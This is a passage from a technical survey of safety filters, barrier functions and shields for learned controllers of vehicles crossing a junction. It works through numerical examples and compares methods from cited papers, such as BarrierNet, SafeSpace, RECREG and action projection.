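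The other remedy is a higher-order barrier function, which applies the same kind of inequality twice. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* gives the general recipe. For B's distance to the zone, it starts with ψ₀ = −p_B, then forms

ψ₁ = (rate of change of ψ₀) + k₁ψ₀ = −v_B − k₁p_B,

and finally requires that the rate of change of ψ₁ plus k₂ψ₁ is zero or more. The command now appears, and the result is

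u ≤ −(k₁ + k₂)v_B − k₁k₂p_B.

This recipe needs no formula for the stopping distance, but it doesn't account for how hard B can brake. With k₁ = k₂ = 1 per second, B starts to brake 20 m before the zone and never needs more than 3.7 m/s². With both constants at 2 per second, B starts to brake at 10 m and would need up to 7.4 m/s², so the program becomes infeasible and B enters the zone.

### The largest of several margins

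For the two cars, there are four component functions: the stopping margins of A and B, and the distances p_A − 8 and p_B − 8 by which each car is past the zone. Their maximum is zero or more whenever at least one car can still stop or has already crossed. (As before, this union leaves out a few safe states.)

At the start, B's stopping margin is 22 m and A's is 20 m, so the maximum equals B's margin. While this holds, the filter restricts only B, and A drives on. The vehicle with more room therefore yields, which is not always the better order. In the earlier example with the tractor, the car's stopping margin is 34 m and the tractor's is 12.5 m, if both can brake at 5 m/s². The filter makes the car yield, although the tractor could have yielded with much gentler braking.

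Difficulty arises when the two stopping margins are equal, because their maximum has a kink there. For example, both margins are 2 m when both cars are 12 m before the zone at 10 m/s. Glotfelter, Cortés and Egerstedt extended barrier functions to such cases in 2017. Their non-smooth theory replaces the gradient at a kink with a set containing the gradients of all the tied functions and every weighted average of them. The inequality must hold for every member of this set, but it is enough to check the tied functions, since an average of numbers that all meet a lower bound also meets it.

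At the tie, both cars therefore have to brake at 4 m/s², although the "or" would be satisfied if only one did. If B is slightly further back, only B's margin counts, and A's command jumps from −4 m/s² to zero. The theory requires one command that satisfies the inequality for all tied functions, and the filter is infeasible where there is none. Molnar and Ames point out that even where such a command exists, real actuators may not accurately reproduce a command that jumps.

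### Smooth composition with a buffer

Molnar and Ames replace the maximum with the log-sum-exp function used for smooth robustness scores, and subtract a buffer b divided by the sharpness. The combined function's rate of change is a weighted average of its components' rates, with most of the weight on the largest margins. When two margins cross, the weights shift gradually, so the command no longer jumps.

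As with those scores, a buffer of ln N for N components keeps unsafe states from counting as safe, but a smaller one can be enough. In the paper's first example, a rectangular robot with a top speed of 1 must get round a rectangular obstacle, so its centre must be left of, right of, above or below an enlarged rectangle. Only two of these boundaries meet at each corner. With a buffer of ln 2 and a sharpness of 2, the smooth boundary comes very close to the true corners, and the robot reaches its goal safely. When Molnar and Ames let the sharpness grow without limit, the sharp corner and the jump in the command returned.

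The method also handles nested formulas. In a second example, three obstacles give 12 functions, joined by "or" within each obstacle and by "and" between obstacles. In a third example, a point has to stay on at least one of four roads, each bounded by two edges. The filter also enforces the inequality outside the safe set, where it requires h to increase, so a point that starts outside the roads returns to them.

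However, the combined function may not be a valid barrier function, even if each component is. The command affects each component differently, and these effects can cancel in the weighted average. Where they cancel, the combined inequality must hold regardless of the command. At the centre of the obstacle, for example, moving in any direction improves one condition as much as it worsens the opposite one, so the constraint would not guide a robot that started there out of the obstacle.

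Partial cancellation can also leave the robot stuck in a safe state. If the goal is exactly behind the middle of the obstacle, the effects of "above" and "below" cancel, and the filter only reduces the robot's forward speed. The robot then stops in front of the obstacle and stays there.

Molnar and Ames also assume unlimited commands. Stopping margins solve this problem for the two cars, because when both brake fully, none of the four components decreases, and so neither does their weighted average. With plain positions and higher-order barriers, a designer would have to check the command limits separately.

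### Combinatorial barrier functions and "at least r of p"

Smoothing changes the safe set slightly. Ong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions*, keep the exact set and avoid the jumps in a different way. Their requirement is that at least r out of p conditions hold, which includes "or" (r = 1) and "and" (r = p). They sort the component functions and take the r-th largest value, h, as the pivot. The safe set consists of the states in which the pivot is zero or more. The filter then imposes one inequality on every component:

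rate of change of h_k ≥ −α(h + |h_k − h|).

For a component at or above the pivot, the right-hand side is −α(h_k), so the ordinary barrier inequality applies. A component below the pivot may fall faster, and its limit loosens the further below the pivot it is. Components can therefore become negative as long as r others stay above zero. The proof uses the non-smooth theory, but the filter is an ordinary quadratic program with p inequalities.

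Nested formulas only change how the program calculates the pivot. For ten cars that share one conflict zone, the filter needs 20 inequalities, two for each car, instead of the 5,120 cases counted earlier.

Ong and colleagues demonstrate this with 11 simulated robots that patrol two separate L-shaped regions and must keep at least four robots in each region at all times. The robots met this requirement throughout the 50 s simulation. The filter has 132 inequalities, which they compare with 5,448 combinations for a direct encoding. The second figure appears to be too low, because there are 11,550 ways to assign four robots to one region and four others to the other.

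Ong and colleagues assume that some command satisfies all p inequalities at once, and leave a full analysis of when this holds to future work. They expect fewer problems when each condition depends on a different robot's command. This is the case for the two cars, where full braking by both satisfies all four inequalities. Their proof that the command is continuous also requires that some command satisfy the inequalities strictly. For moving cars, a designer can ensure this by calculating the stopping margin with a braking rate slightly below the true limit.

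The looser limits still affect cars that don't have to yield. In the running example, suppose the policy commands constant speeds for both cars and γ is 1 per second. The filter starts to brake B 20 m before the zone. Shortly afterwards, it brakes A too, at up to 0.7 m/s², even though A crosses first.

The effect is larger near a tie. While both limits apply, the difference between the two stopping margins grows by a factor of about 2.7 per second. A difference of 2 m is enough for A to go ahead. If the difference is only 2 cm when braking starts, A slows to about 1 m/s first. In an exact tie, both cars stop and neither crosses.

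### Choosing one margin at each time step

A controller that acts in time steps can avoid derivatives. It can calculate each margin at the next step and require that at least one of them is still, say, 90% of the largest margin now. With a 0/1 variable z_i for each component and a large constant M, this becomes

h_i(next state) ≥ 0.9·h(current state) − M(1 − z_i), with at least one z_i equal to 1.

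For "at least r of p", at least r of the variables must be 1, and h is again the r-th largest margin. It is enough for some permitted command to preserve at least one margin in this way. The component functions need not be differentiable, and no single command has to preserve every margin.

In the tie at 12 m, with steps of 0.1 s, the program makes one car brake at 4 m/s² and leaves the other alone. The braking car then has the larger margin at the next step, which favors the same choice again, so neither car gets stuck. However, the command can jump from one step to the next when a different choice becomes optimal. The search over the 0/1 variables can also take too long at a large junction, although with two cars the controller can solve four small problems and keep the best result.

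### Uniting safe sets under command limits

The stopping margins work well because full braking satisfies every inequality. In other systems, engineers may know several safe sets, each with its own controller, whose inequalities conflict. Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpace*, unite such sets into a larger one when the commands are limited. They add an auxiliary variable ω, which the filter chooses along with the command:

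rate of change of h_k ≥ −α(h_k) − ω·ρ(h_k − h), with ω ≥ 0.

The function ρ is zero when h_k equals the pivot h and positive otherwise. The pivot must therefore always satisfy the ordinary inequality, while a large enough ω can relax the inequality for every other h_k. An extra term in the filter's objective, proportional to ω², penalizes this relaxation.

The table compares the filters when they start to act. Both cars are travelling at 10 m/s, γ is 1 per second, and the policy holds both speeds. Each entry gives the accelerations of A and B in m/s². The *SafeSpace* row assumes that ρ squares the difference and that ω² has a weight of 0.1.

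| Filter | Both cars 12 m before the zone | A 12 m, B 14 m before the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Largest margin, non-smooth | −4.0 and −4.0 | 0 and −3.0 |
| Smooth, sharpness 2, buffer ln 2 | −4.0 and −4.0 | −0.1 and −3.2 |
| Combinatorial | −4.0 and −4.0 | −2.0 and −3.0 |
| *SafeSpace* | −4.0 and −4.0 | −0.1 and −3.0 |
| 0/1 variables, steps of 0.1 s | 0 and −4.0, or the reverse | 0 and −3.0 |

The auxiliary variable removes almost all the unnecessary braking that the combinatorial filter imposes on A. The *SafeSpace* filter is also continuous and keeps the state in the united set, provided that the safe sets are conjunctively compatible. This means that wherever the sets overlap, some permitted command satisfies the ordinary inequalities of all the sets that contain the current state. Ong and colleagues note that requiring this only for the functions that tie with the pivot would be enough.

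This can easily fail for a vehicle approaching a junction. Suppose the filter controls only vehicle A, and A is 10 m before the zone at 10 m/s. B will enter the zone in 1.56 s whatever A does. A can brake at 5 m/s² and stop at the edge of the zone, or accelerate at 2 m/s² and leave just as B arrives. Any constant command in between leads to a collision. Both options are safe, so the state belongs to both sets, but no single command satisfies both inequalities. A continuous filter can't handle this state, so the controller has to choose one option and keep to it.

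#### Safe sets from backup manoeuvres

*SafeSpace* also covers safe sets that have no formula. The controller simulates a backup manoeuvre from the current state for a fixed time. If the simulated path satisfies the constraint throughout and ends in a set already known to be safe, the current state is safe. The program checks the path at a finite number of moments and assumes that the constraint also holds between them.

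For the two cars, one backup manoeuvre could be full throttle for A and full braking for B. It would show that the state with A at −6 m and B at −9 m is safe, which the four simple margins miss. The opposite manoeuvre would cover the states in which B can go first. But where either car can go first, the two manoeuvres use opposite commands, so a designer would have to check whether they are compatible.

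Ong and colleagues tested the method in simulation on two spacecraft problems. In the first, a satellite with weak actuators had to keep its heat shield pointed within 80° of a given direction while following a target that moved in and out of the permitted range. With five backup sets, the satellite stayed safe and could follow the target to the edge of that range, which it couldn't do with one set. In the second, a spacecraft near the asteroid Bennu could follow its planned orbit much more closely with four sets than with one.

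### Learning a barrier function

When there is no formula for the stopping distance, a network can learn the barrier function. Manda and colleagues start with a smooth lower bound on the combined constraint c and subtract the output of a network that is never negative:

learned h = smooth lower bound on c − network output.

The learned function can therefore never classify a collision as safe, whatever the network's weights are. The network only has to learn how much the limits on the command reduce the margin. For example, when A is at −6 m and B is at −8 m, c is 8 m but a collision is certain, so the network would have to output at least 8.

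Training uses two loss terms. The first measures how far the function is from solving the Hamilton–Jacobi equation for the largest controlled invariant set, and the second penalises states where no permitted command satisfies the barrier inequality. Training requires only sampled states, without simulated driving.

Manda and colleagues tested the method on a point with limited acceleration, the same model used here for a single car, and on a simplified aircraft with seven state variables. Both had to avoid several rectangular obstacles. The table gives the average amount by which the best permitted command violates the inequality, and the share of the constraint set that the learned function classifies as safe.

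| Training method | Point: average violation | Point: share accepted | Aircraft: average violation | Aircraft: share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both loss terms, targeted sampling | 0.011 | 62% | 0.081 | 70% |
| Barrier inequality only | 0.00008 | 0% | 0.0003 | under 0.001% |
| Search for counterexamples (NCBF) | 0.177 | 100% | 0.240 | 58% |
| DeepReach, an earlier neural reachability method | 0.195 | 98% | 0.500 | 95% |

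Neither column is very informative without the other. A function that accepts no states has almost no violations but would make a useless filter, while one that accepts every state outside the obstacles ignores the limits on acceleration. The combined method is a reasonable compromise, but its average violation isn't zero, so it accepts some states as safe from which the filter may fail. Manda and colleagues acknowledge that the learned set has no guarantee and that the network works only for the obstacle layout it was trained on.

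### Why a policy can come to depend on its filter

A filter can also run while the policy is training. B's actual acceleration is then the lower of the policy's output and the filter's limit. When the limit applies, a small change in the policy's output doesn't change B's motion, so the gradient is zero. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because every output above the limit gets the same reward.

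A policy that always outputs zero acceleration therefore crosses the junction as safely as one that has learned to brake, so training does not favor the policy that brakes. If the filter later fails or someone removes it, the zero-acceleration policy drives B into the zone at 10 m/s.

Adding the filter only after training causes a different mismatch, and the BarrierNet paper criticises earlier work for this. The filter changes the policy's commands, which may lead the vehicle into states that were absent from training. Whether the vehicle completes its task then depends on whether the filter's program stays feasible, which training did not take into account.

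### BarrierNet: the filter as the last layer

*Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* makes the filter part of the network, both in training and on the road. The last layer is a quadratic program with higher-order barrier constraints, whose solution is differentiable. Other parts of the network set the constants k₁ and k₂ and the program's objective, which determines the reference command. Where a fixed filter would block the gradient, it can still reach k₁ and k₂, so training can change the limit itself, for example by making B brake earlier and more gently.

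The barrier functions come from a temporal-logic formula. For a condition that must hold from the start, the function is the condition itself. For a deadline, the program adds a term that shrinks with time. Suppose B must be past the zone within 10 s, so p_B − 8 has to rise from −40 m to zero or more. Adding 41 − 4.2t gives a function that starts at 1 and stays non-negative only if B stays level with or ahead of a moving line. The line starts at −33 m and passes the far edge of the zone just before the deadline. B still has enough time to let A go first.

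The formulas may contain "and", "always" and "eventually", but not "or", "until" or nested time operators. A designer would therefore have to choose beforehand whether A or B goes first, for instance by requiring B to stay before the zone for the first 3.8 s. This guarantees safety only if A has left the zone by then.

An earlier version of the method optimised only the robustness score. Its program often became infeasible under tight command limits, which ended training early. The newer version adds a feasibility margin to the training objective, based on ψ₁ in the notation used here, but this doesn't guarantee feasibility. If ψ₁ is positive, a large enough k₂ always makes the inequality satisfiable at that moment, but it can still become unsatisfiable later. For example, with k₁ = 2 per second, ψ₁ stays positive for a car travelling at 10 m/s until it is 5 m from the zone, even though the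 car needs 10 m to stop.

If the program stays feasible, the formula holds, at least in continuous time. A plain network trained on the same score has no program that can become infeasible, but it can violate the formula when training settles on a poor solution or when a run starts from a state unlike those in training. In simulations of a robot moving in a plane, the paper reports high robustness under tight limits and clearly better results than with fixed barrier constants.

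### Barrier values as a reward

*Beyond Safety Filtering* uses the barrier inequality to train the policy, and the vehicles execute the policy's commands without a filter. At each step, the training program inserts the commands of all vehicles into the inequality and applies a penalty only if they violate it. The penalty grows linearly with the violation, up to a maximum of 1. The vehicles also get a reward for making progress along their paths.

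Unlike a collision penalty, this reward responds to a bad command immediately, while the vehicles are still apart. It also accounts for what both vehicles in a pair are doing. The barrier inequality depends on how the distance between them changes, while a distance penalty is the same for two cars 3 m apart whether they are approaching or separating.

In the simulation, model vehicles with a 16 cm wheelbase and a top speed of 1 m/s crossed a four-way junction with several lanes. The study compared the barrier reward with two common alternatives, a penalty for short distances and a penalty for a short time to collision at constant speed. In 60 s tests, a policy earned 1 point for each vehicle that reached its exit and lost 1 point for each collision, with a small deduction for discomfort.

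| Reward used in training | Average score over all settings | Standard deviation across settings | Best score | Correction a filter would make to the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier inequality | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The last column shows how much each policy would depend on a filter. The test program solved the filter's quadratic program at each step and recorded the size of the correction, but executed the original command. The policy trained with the barrier reward needed the least correction.

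The barrier reward's main advantage seems to be that it is easier to tune. It has one safety setting and worked for all nine values tested, while the alternatives have two settings each and often failed. The best time-to-collision policy came close. It used the lowest tested value of one setting and the highest of the other, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap further. The score combines exits and collisions, so 8.5 points could mean about nine exits and no collisions, or twelve exits and three collisions.

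The barrier function here is the distance between two vehicles, and the reward does not specify which vehicle goes first. When a pair violates the inequality, both vehicles receive the penalty. The policy has to learn the order. In one crossing that the study illustrates, a vehicle slows down near the shared area to let another pass.

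## Limiting the controller's actions during training

Barrier functions restrict commands indirectly, by limiting how fast a margin may shrink. A program called a shield can also work out which commands are safe in the current state and restrict the policy to them, starting with the first training run. The shield can hide unsafe commands from the policy, replace them with a fallback such as braking, change them to the nearest safe command, or form the last layer of the network. These methods are fairly simple when the safe commands form a single range, but an "or" in the constraint can split them into two ranges with a gap between them.

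### Two safe ranges with a collision in between

Suppose A holds its speed of 10 m/s from −30 m, so it is in the zone from 3.0 to 3.8 s, and the policy controls only B. This time B starts at −28 m, also at 10 m/s. To go second, B must still be before the zone at 3.8 s, so 38 − ½b(3.8)² ≤ 28, which requires braking at 1.39 m/s² or more. To go first, B must have covered 36 m by 3.0 s, so 30 + 4.5a ≥ 36, which requires an acceleration of at least 1.33 m/s². If B holds one command until the conflict is over, the safe commands are

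−5 to −1.39 m/s² or 1.33 to 2 m/s².

Every command in between, including coasting, leads to a collision.

The gap exists partly because B has to hold its command. A shield that checks only the next 0.1 s would let B coast, since B can still brake later. B could coast for 1.8 s, after which only full braking prevents a collision. But after just 0.55 s, B could no longer go first, because it would need to accelerate at more than 2 m/s². A shield that assumes held commands intervenes earlier and more gently, but it must handle the gap.

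### Masking and braking fallbacks

If the policy chooses from a finite list of commands, the shield can test each one and remove those that fail. This is called action masking. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, call such a shield a pre-shield because it acts before the policy chooses. A post-shield overwrites the choice afterwards.

Suppose B can choose between −4, −2, 0, 1 and 2 m/s², and the policy gives these commands probabilities of 5, 15, 50, 20 and 10%. The mask removes 0 and 1. The program then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 30%, which gives 17% for −4, 50% for −2 and 33% for 2. In Q-learning, the algorithm must also leave out masked commands when it looks for the best command in the next state, so that it doesn't value that state by a command B will never carry out.

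The gap causes no difficulty here, because the policy chooses from a list of separate commands and the mask removes any that fall in the gap. The list must be fine enough to include at least one allowed command. If it contained only −1, 0 and 1 m/s², the mask would remove them all. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* cites a driving study in which the policy reached the goal less often with masking than with projection, possibly because it had only three commands to choose from.

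A post-shield with a fallback is even simpler. If B's command fails the test, B brakes at 5 m/s² instead. Suppose the policy always outputs zero and the shield checks it every 0.1 s. B then brakes fully for 0.6 s, slowing to 7 m/s. After that, coasting is safe, and B enters the zone at 3.87 s, just after A has left. The passengers feel a sharp jolt, but the shield intervenes only six times.

Other shields first search for a better replacement. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes one in which the policy ranks several commands and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. Another shield draws random commands near the rejected one and executes the closest that passes, or a fallback if none does. In the gap example, no command within 1 m/s² of zero would pass, so the second shield would often brake even though B could have gone first.

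### What projection does near the middle of the gap

Projection executes the safe command closest to the policy's output. For B, the middle of the gap between safe commands is −0.03 m/s². If the policy outputs −0.02 m/s², B accelerates at 1.33 m/s², and if it outputs −0.03 m/s², B brakes at 1.39 m/s². A difference of 0.01 m/s², too small for a passenger to feel, therefore determines which car goes first. Projection selects a command only by its distance from the policy's output, so it may pick the worse order.

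A policy centred on zero acceleration needs constant correction. If it always outputs zero, the shield makes B accelerate at 1.33 m/s². Because this is the smallest safe acceleration, zero is still unsafe 0.1 s later, and the shield corrects all 30 commands until A arrives. If exploration randomly varies the commands around zero, typically by 0.5 m/s², the shield corrects more than 99% of the first commands, changing about 52% to acceleration and 48% to braking.

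With new random noise at every step, B may also switch between accelerating and braking. Each command is safe if B holds it, so B always has a safe command available. But when the accelerating and braking roughly cancel out, B loses time. After 0.55 s it can no longer go first and has to brake at 1.9 m/s² instead of 1.39 m/s².

Much of the theory does not cover this case. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) assume that the safe commands form a convex set, which guarantees a single closest command. They call this assumption mild because designers usually approximate the safe set with a convex set inside it. In the gap example, a convex approximation must leave out one of the two ranges, so someone must already have decided the order.

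### Limits in the output layer

A network can also have a last layer that produces only safe commands. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposes a simple version for continuous commands, which stretches or compresses the full range of commands onto the safe range:

new command = lowest safe + (output − lowest possible) × (width of safe range) / (width of full range).

The paper requires both ranges to have the same centre, although the arithmetic works for any single range. The arithmetic doesn't work for B, because a single range containing both braking and acceleration also contains the gap between them.

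Brosowsky's *Constrained Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Environments* develops a more general architecture called ConstraintNet. The network receives the current limits as an extra input, and its last layer maps an intermediate result into the permitted region. For a convex region with corners, the layer can output a weighted average of the corners, with positive weights that add up to 1. The result always lies inside the region, whatever the rest of the network computes, and the layer adds almost no computing time.

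Brosowsky applied this to a controller trained by reinforcement learning to follow another vehicle. In each state, an extension of RSS supplies the accelerations that formally rule out rear-end collisions. The RSS distance formula can illustrate such a limit using the earlier example, with both cars at 15 m/s. At a gap of 24 m, the rear car may accelerate at up to about 1.2 m/s² during its response time, while at 20 m it must brake at about 0.8 m/s² or harder. In both cases the safe commands form one range with an upper limit. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 study by Brosowsky and colleagues found that this kind of masking converged slightly faster than projection.

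Averaging the corners fails at a junction. The two safe ranges for B are −5 to −1.39 m/s² and 1.33 to 2 m/s². The plain average of these four end points is −0.76 m/s², which lies in the unsafe gap between the ranges.

### Choosing the branch first

Splitting the decision between two network outputs solves this problem. The first output gives the probability of "B first" or "B second", and the mask removes any option that has no safe commands left. The second sets the acceleration within the chosen option's range, using the formula above. With a full range of −5 to 2 m/s², an output of zero means braking at 2.4 m/s² if B goes second and accelerating at 1.8 m/s² if B goes first. Both are safe, so a policy centred on zero needs no correction.

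Brosowsky's thesis uses a related structure to predict whether another vehicle will cut in. The network outputs two trajectories, one for cutting in and one for passing, and constraints keep them laterally separated.

Splitting the decision has drawbacks. The program must identify the ranges, and with several crossing vehicles there can be a range for every gap in the traffic. The policy should also keep the same branch at each step unless that branch closes, or B will lose time by switching. The policy must still be trained to choose a branch, which is a decision between a few options, like the choice of order that Tram and colleagues trained.

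### Solving one program for each side

In *The Design of Performance Guaranteed Autonomous Vehicle Control for Optimal Motion*, Németh and Gáspár (2021) kept the projection and made the solver try every branch of the "or" constraint. A neural network proposes an acceleration for one car at a junction without traffic lights. A supervisor then looks for the acceleration closest to the proposed one that satisfies the collision constraint, the speed limit, and the engine and brake limits.

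The constraint uses the two cars' distances from the point where their paths cross. With one distance plotted on each axis, the forbidden region is a circle around the origin, with a radius of 8 m in the examples. The two tangents from the current state to the circle form a wedge, and the next state must lie outside it, on one side *or* the other. The supervisor solves an ordinary quadratic program for each side and keeps the result closest to the network's proposal. With three other cars, there are eight combinations of sides.

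This always finds the closest command, but the size of the correction still determines the order. The guarantee also does not hold in states where the constraint as written has no solution. In the first example, the controlled car is 40 m before the crossing point and another is 36 m before it, both at 50 km/h. They are heading into the wedge, and to leave it within one step of 0.05 s, the controlled car would have to brake at about 98 m/s², which no car can do. The simulated car still slowed down and kept its distance, presumably because the supervisor used whatever braking was available. The supervisor also assumes that the other cars hold their speed.

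Németh and Gáspár trained the network in 500 random scenarios, each with one to seven vehicles, and kept the supervisor active throughout. The car kept the 8 m distance in the four simulated examples they report, but these individual demonstrations don't provide a collision rate.

*Hierarchical motion control strategies for handling interactions of automated vehicles* (Németh and Gáspár, 2023) extends the design to several controlled cars and tests it on small indoor vehicles. It describes the constraint as allowing only one vehicle at a time within the safe distance of the crossing point. The circle is less strict, because with a radius of 8 m it allows two cars to be 6 m from the point at the same time (36 + 36 is more than 64). Ruling this out would require a square, as in the four inequalities for the conflict zone.

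### Which command gets the credit

When a shield changes a command, the learning algorithm can record either the policy's command or the one the car executed. Suppose the policy outputs 0 m/s², the shield changes it to 1.33 m/s², and B crosses safely.

| What the algorithm records | What it learns in the gap example |
|---|---|
| Proposed command, ordinary reward | 0 worked, and so did everything else from −0.02 to 1.33 |
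| Proposed command, reward minus a penalty for the correction | 0 worked, but commands nearer to 1.33 are better |
| Executed command, ordinary reward | 1.33 worked; nothing about 0 |
| Both the penalised proposal and the executed command | 1.33 worked, and 0 was worse |

Under the first option, different proposals earn the same reward, a problem already described for barrier-function filters. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the future reward of each command, and then adjust the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. A perfect critic's estimate would be constant between −0.02 and 1.33, so the algorithm would not adjust the policy there. An inaccurate critic's estimate may still slope in that range, which can help by accident.

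Another approach makes the projection part of the policy and differentiates through it. The critic then evaluates only safe commands, so it has no flat region. But the derivative of the projection is zero at a proposal of 0, so the policy still gets no gradient there. B loses the whole gradient because it has only one command. With several commands, such as steering and braking, the projection removes only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the edge of the safe set.

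Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same under both approaches. Every training update is also identical for a common family of algorithms that use random policies and estimate only the value of states. The approaches differ for deterministic policies. In their experiments, aliasing did more damage when the projection was part of the policy, but with suitable corrections that approach matched or outperformed the other.

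The usual fix is a penalty on the squared distance between the proposed and executed commands, which restores the gradient. In the gap, however, this penalty pushes the policy towards the nearest edge. A policy at 0 learns to accelerate and one at −0.1 learns to brake, regardless of which order is better. A fixed penalty for each correction avoids this bias, but it is constant inside the gap and so provides no gradient there.

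Recording the executed command is a problem for algorithms that can learn only from commands the current policy produced, because the policy did not produce 1.33. The branch-first design avoids this problem because the car always executes the command the policy chose.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested these options on a simulated quadrotor with five learning algorithms and ten training runs each. The penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection. Recording the executed command seemed to help only with projection and made replacement worse. Without a penalty, replacement did better than projection or masking and intervened much less often. The replacements were random safe commands, which usually lie well inside the safe set. Projection always gives a command on the edge of that set, where the next command is likely to need correcting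 again.

### A learned fallback: RECREG

To specify a fallback such as full braking, the designer must know what is safe. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train the fallback as a second policy, only to minimise the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. The shield estimates the risk of executing the main policy's command once and following the fallback policy from then on. If that risk exceeds the budget for the step, the fallback policy chooses the command instead. The budgets for all the steps add up to the total risk the designer accepts, so a total of 1% over 50 steps could mean 0.02% per step.

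In the gap example, coasting would pass this test at first, because the fallback policy could still brake afterwards. With an accurate risk estimate, the shield would not interfere with B for 1.8 s.

An earlier method, Recovery RL, estimates risk under the combined behaviour of the two policies. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that this rejects commands unnecessarily, because it counts the main policy's later risks against the present command. Recovery RL also records the proposed command as if the car had executed it, whereas RECREG gives a rejected command a value of zero and updates the executed command's value normally, so the main policy learns to stop proposing unsafe commands.

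Giving rejected commands a value of zero works because the theory assumes rewards are never negative, which makes zero the worst possible value. Many driving rewards, however, penalize time and discomfort. If every safe crossing has a negative value, a rejected command looks like the best choice. Adding a large enough constant to the reward at each step would make the rewards nonnegative, but it would also reward cars for taking longer to cross.

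The strength of the guarantee depends on what the program knows:

- If it knows the probability of every transition between states, the accepted risk holds from the start of training.
- If it estimates these probabilities from data, the guarantee holds with high probability once it has tried every command in every state often enough. The required number grows with the number of states and with (H/ε)², where H is the number of steps ahead and ε the permitted error. For 20 steps and an error of 0.001, that factor alone is 400 million.
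- If it learns the risk directly, the guarantee holds only after training has converged.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the first version with ProbShield, another shield that is given the transition probabilities, on four small tasks. RECREG achieved a higher return on all of them. Its safety probability was 95.1% on a task that required 96%, a shortfall within the measurement error, and at least 99.7% on the others. None of the tests involved driving, and a risk of 1–5% per run would be far too high for a junction. The method's proofs also require a finite list of states and commands. A version with neural networks reduced violations in a video game, but its safety depends on an accurate learned model.

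### Overcautious vehicles and hidden faults

A common objection is that shields make vehicles wait too much. Song (2025), in *Differentiable Model Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Mobility at Urban Intersections*, provides some evidence from a simulated junction without signals, with up to 10 cars and 15 delivery robots. The mask forbids any command that would lead to a collision if all the other cars and robots kept their current velocity. Song's own method uses learned networks to predict the outcome and shifts each command one small step in the direction that lowers predicted risk.

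| Method | Collisions | Success rate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 18.5% | 25.4% | 12.5 s |
| Penalty for being close to others | 11.2% | 52.3% | 14.8 s |
| Masking | 7.1% | 61.5% | 18.2 s |
| Small learned correction | 4.8% | 81.6% | 14.2 s |

Masking increased the delay by almost half, which Song attributes to vehicles stopping completely when slowing down would have been enough. But masking also more than doubled the success rate, so the shorter delay hardly made the unmasked policy more efficient. The mask was too strict in some states and too lenient in others because real traffic does not move at a constant velocity.

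The learned correction did better on every measure except the delay without a safeguard. It has no guarantee either, and a collision rate of 4.8% is still very high. Small corrections also suit situations where slightly gentler driving is slightly safer. From the middle of the gap, a small correction in either direction still leads to a collision, though later corrections may add up.

A shield's caution depends mostly on what it assumes about other drivers. If it assumes that A may accelerate at 2 m/s² instead of holding its speed, A could arrive at 2.42 s. B would then have to accelerate at 4.1 m/s² to go first, so B always has to yield. Such a shield will look overcautious in ordinary traffic. A better-founded assumption would fix this, while removing the shield would only hide the risk.

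Shields do not always reduce performance. In the quadrotor tests, policies trained with a shield and a penalty earned more reward than the average unshielded policy. Könighofer and colleagues report similar findings from several studies, for tasks where safety and performance require the same behaviour. Hovering is such a task, because the quadrotor gains nothing from entering dangerous states. These results may not carry over to a car at a junction, which can save time by taking a risk.

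The objection that a shield hides a bad policy has better support. In Németh and Gáspár's 2021 example with seven cars, the network's own command was unsafe for much of the first 8 s. The supervisor made the car brake as hard as possible until 5.5 s and then accelerate as hard as possible. Training didn't correct the network because the reward has no penalty for needing a correction. At every step it gives 10 points per metre travelled and subtracts 0.1 times the squared acceleration, so the network loses no reward by always proposing to drive on.

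Penalizing corrections reduces the policy's dependence on the shield, and the number of interventions shows how much dependence remains. Könighofer and colleagues also describe a method that records each unsafe action the policy proposes and replays it to the policy, so that it learns to avoid the action faster. If the shield could fail on the road, the finished policy still needs to be tested without it, at least in simulation.

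## Checking a trained braking network against the constraint

A shield keeps an unsafe network from causing collisions only while the shield itself works. Proving that the network never needs a shield is harder, and testing can't do it because a test covers only the states it reaches. A verifier is a program that can help because it reasons about whole regions of states at once, but someone must first express "the cars never collide" as a property of the network alone.

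### From endless driving to one decision

Suppose a network controls B and sets a new acceleration every 0.1 s, and B has to stay before the zone until A is past it. As before, the controlled invariant set contains the states in which B's stopping margin m = −p_B − v_B²/10 is zero or more. A command u is permitted if B can still stop at the next decision, T seconds later, which works out as

(1 + u/5)(v_B·T + ½uT²) ≤ m.

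At 10 m/s with a margin of 1 m, B may coast. With a margin of 0.5 m it must brake at about 2.5 m/s² or harder, and with no margin it must brake at the full 5 m/s².

If the network outputs a permitted command in every state of the set, B can still stop at the next decision and every one after it. So the proof only has to cover a single decision in every state of the set.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) prove a general version of this argument in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. The verifier searches for a state in the invariant set where the network gives a command that is not permitted. If no such state exists, the vehicle is safe for an unlimited time. A counterexample does not necessarily lead to a crash, because the vehicle might never reach that state or the other drivers might behave better than the worst case.

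The property that the network must satisfy can be short. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) considers a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 units. The car never leaves the road if, for any current reading x and previous reading y between −3.25 and 3.25, the network's output is within 1.25 of y − 2x.

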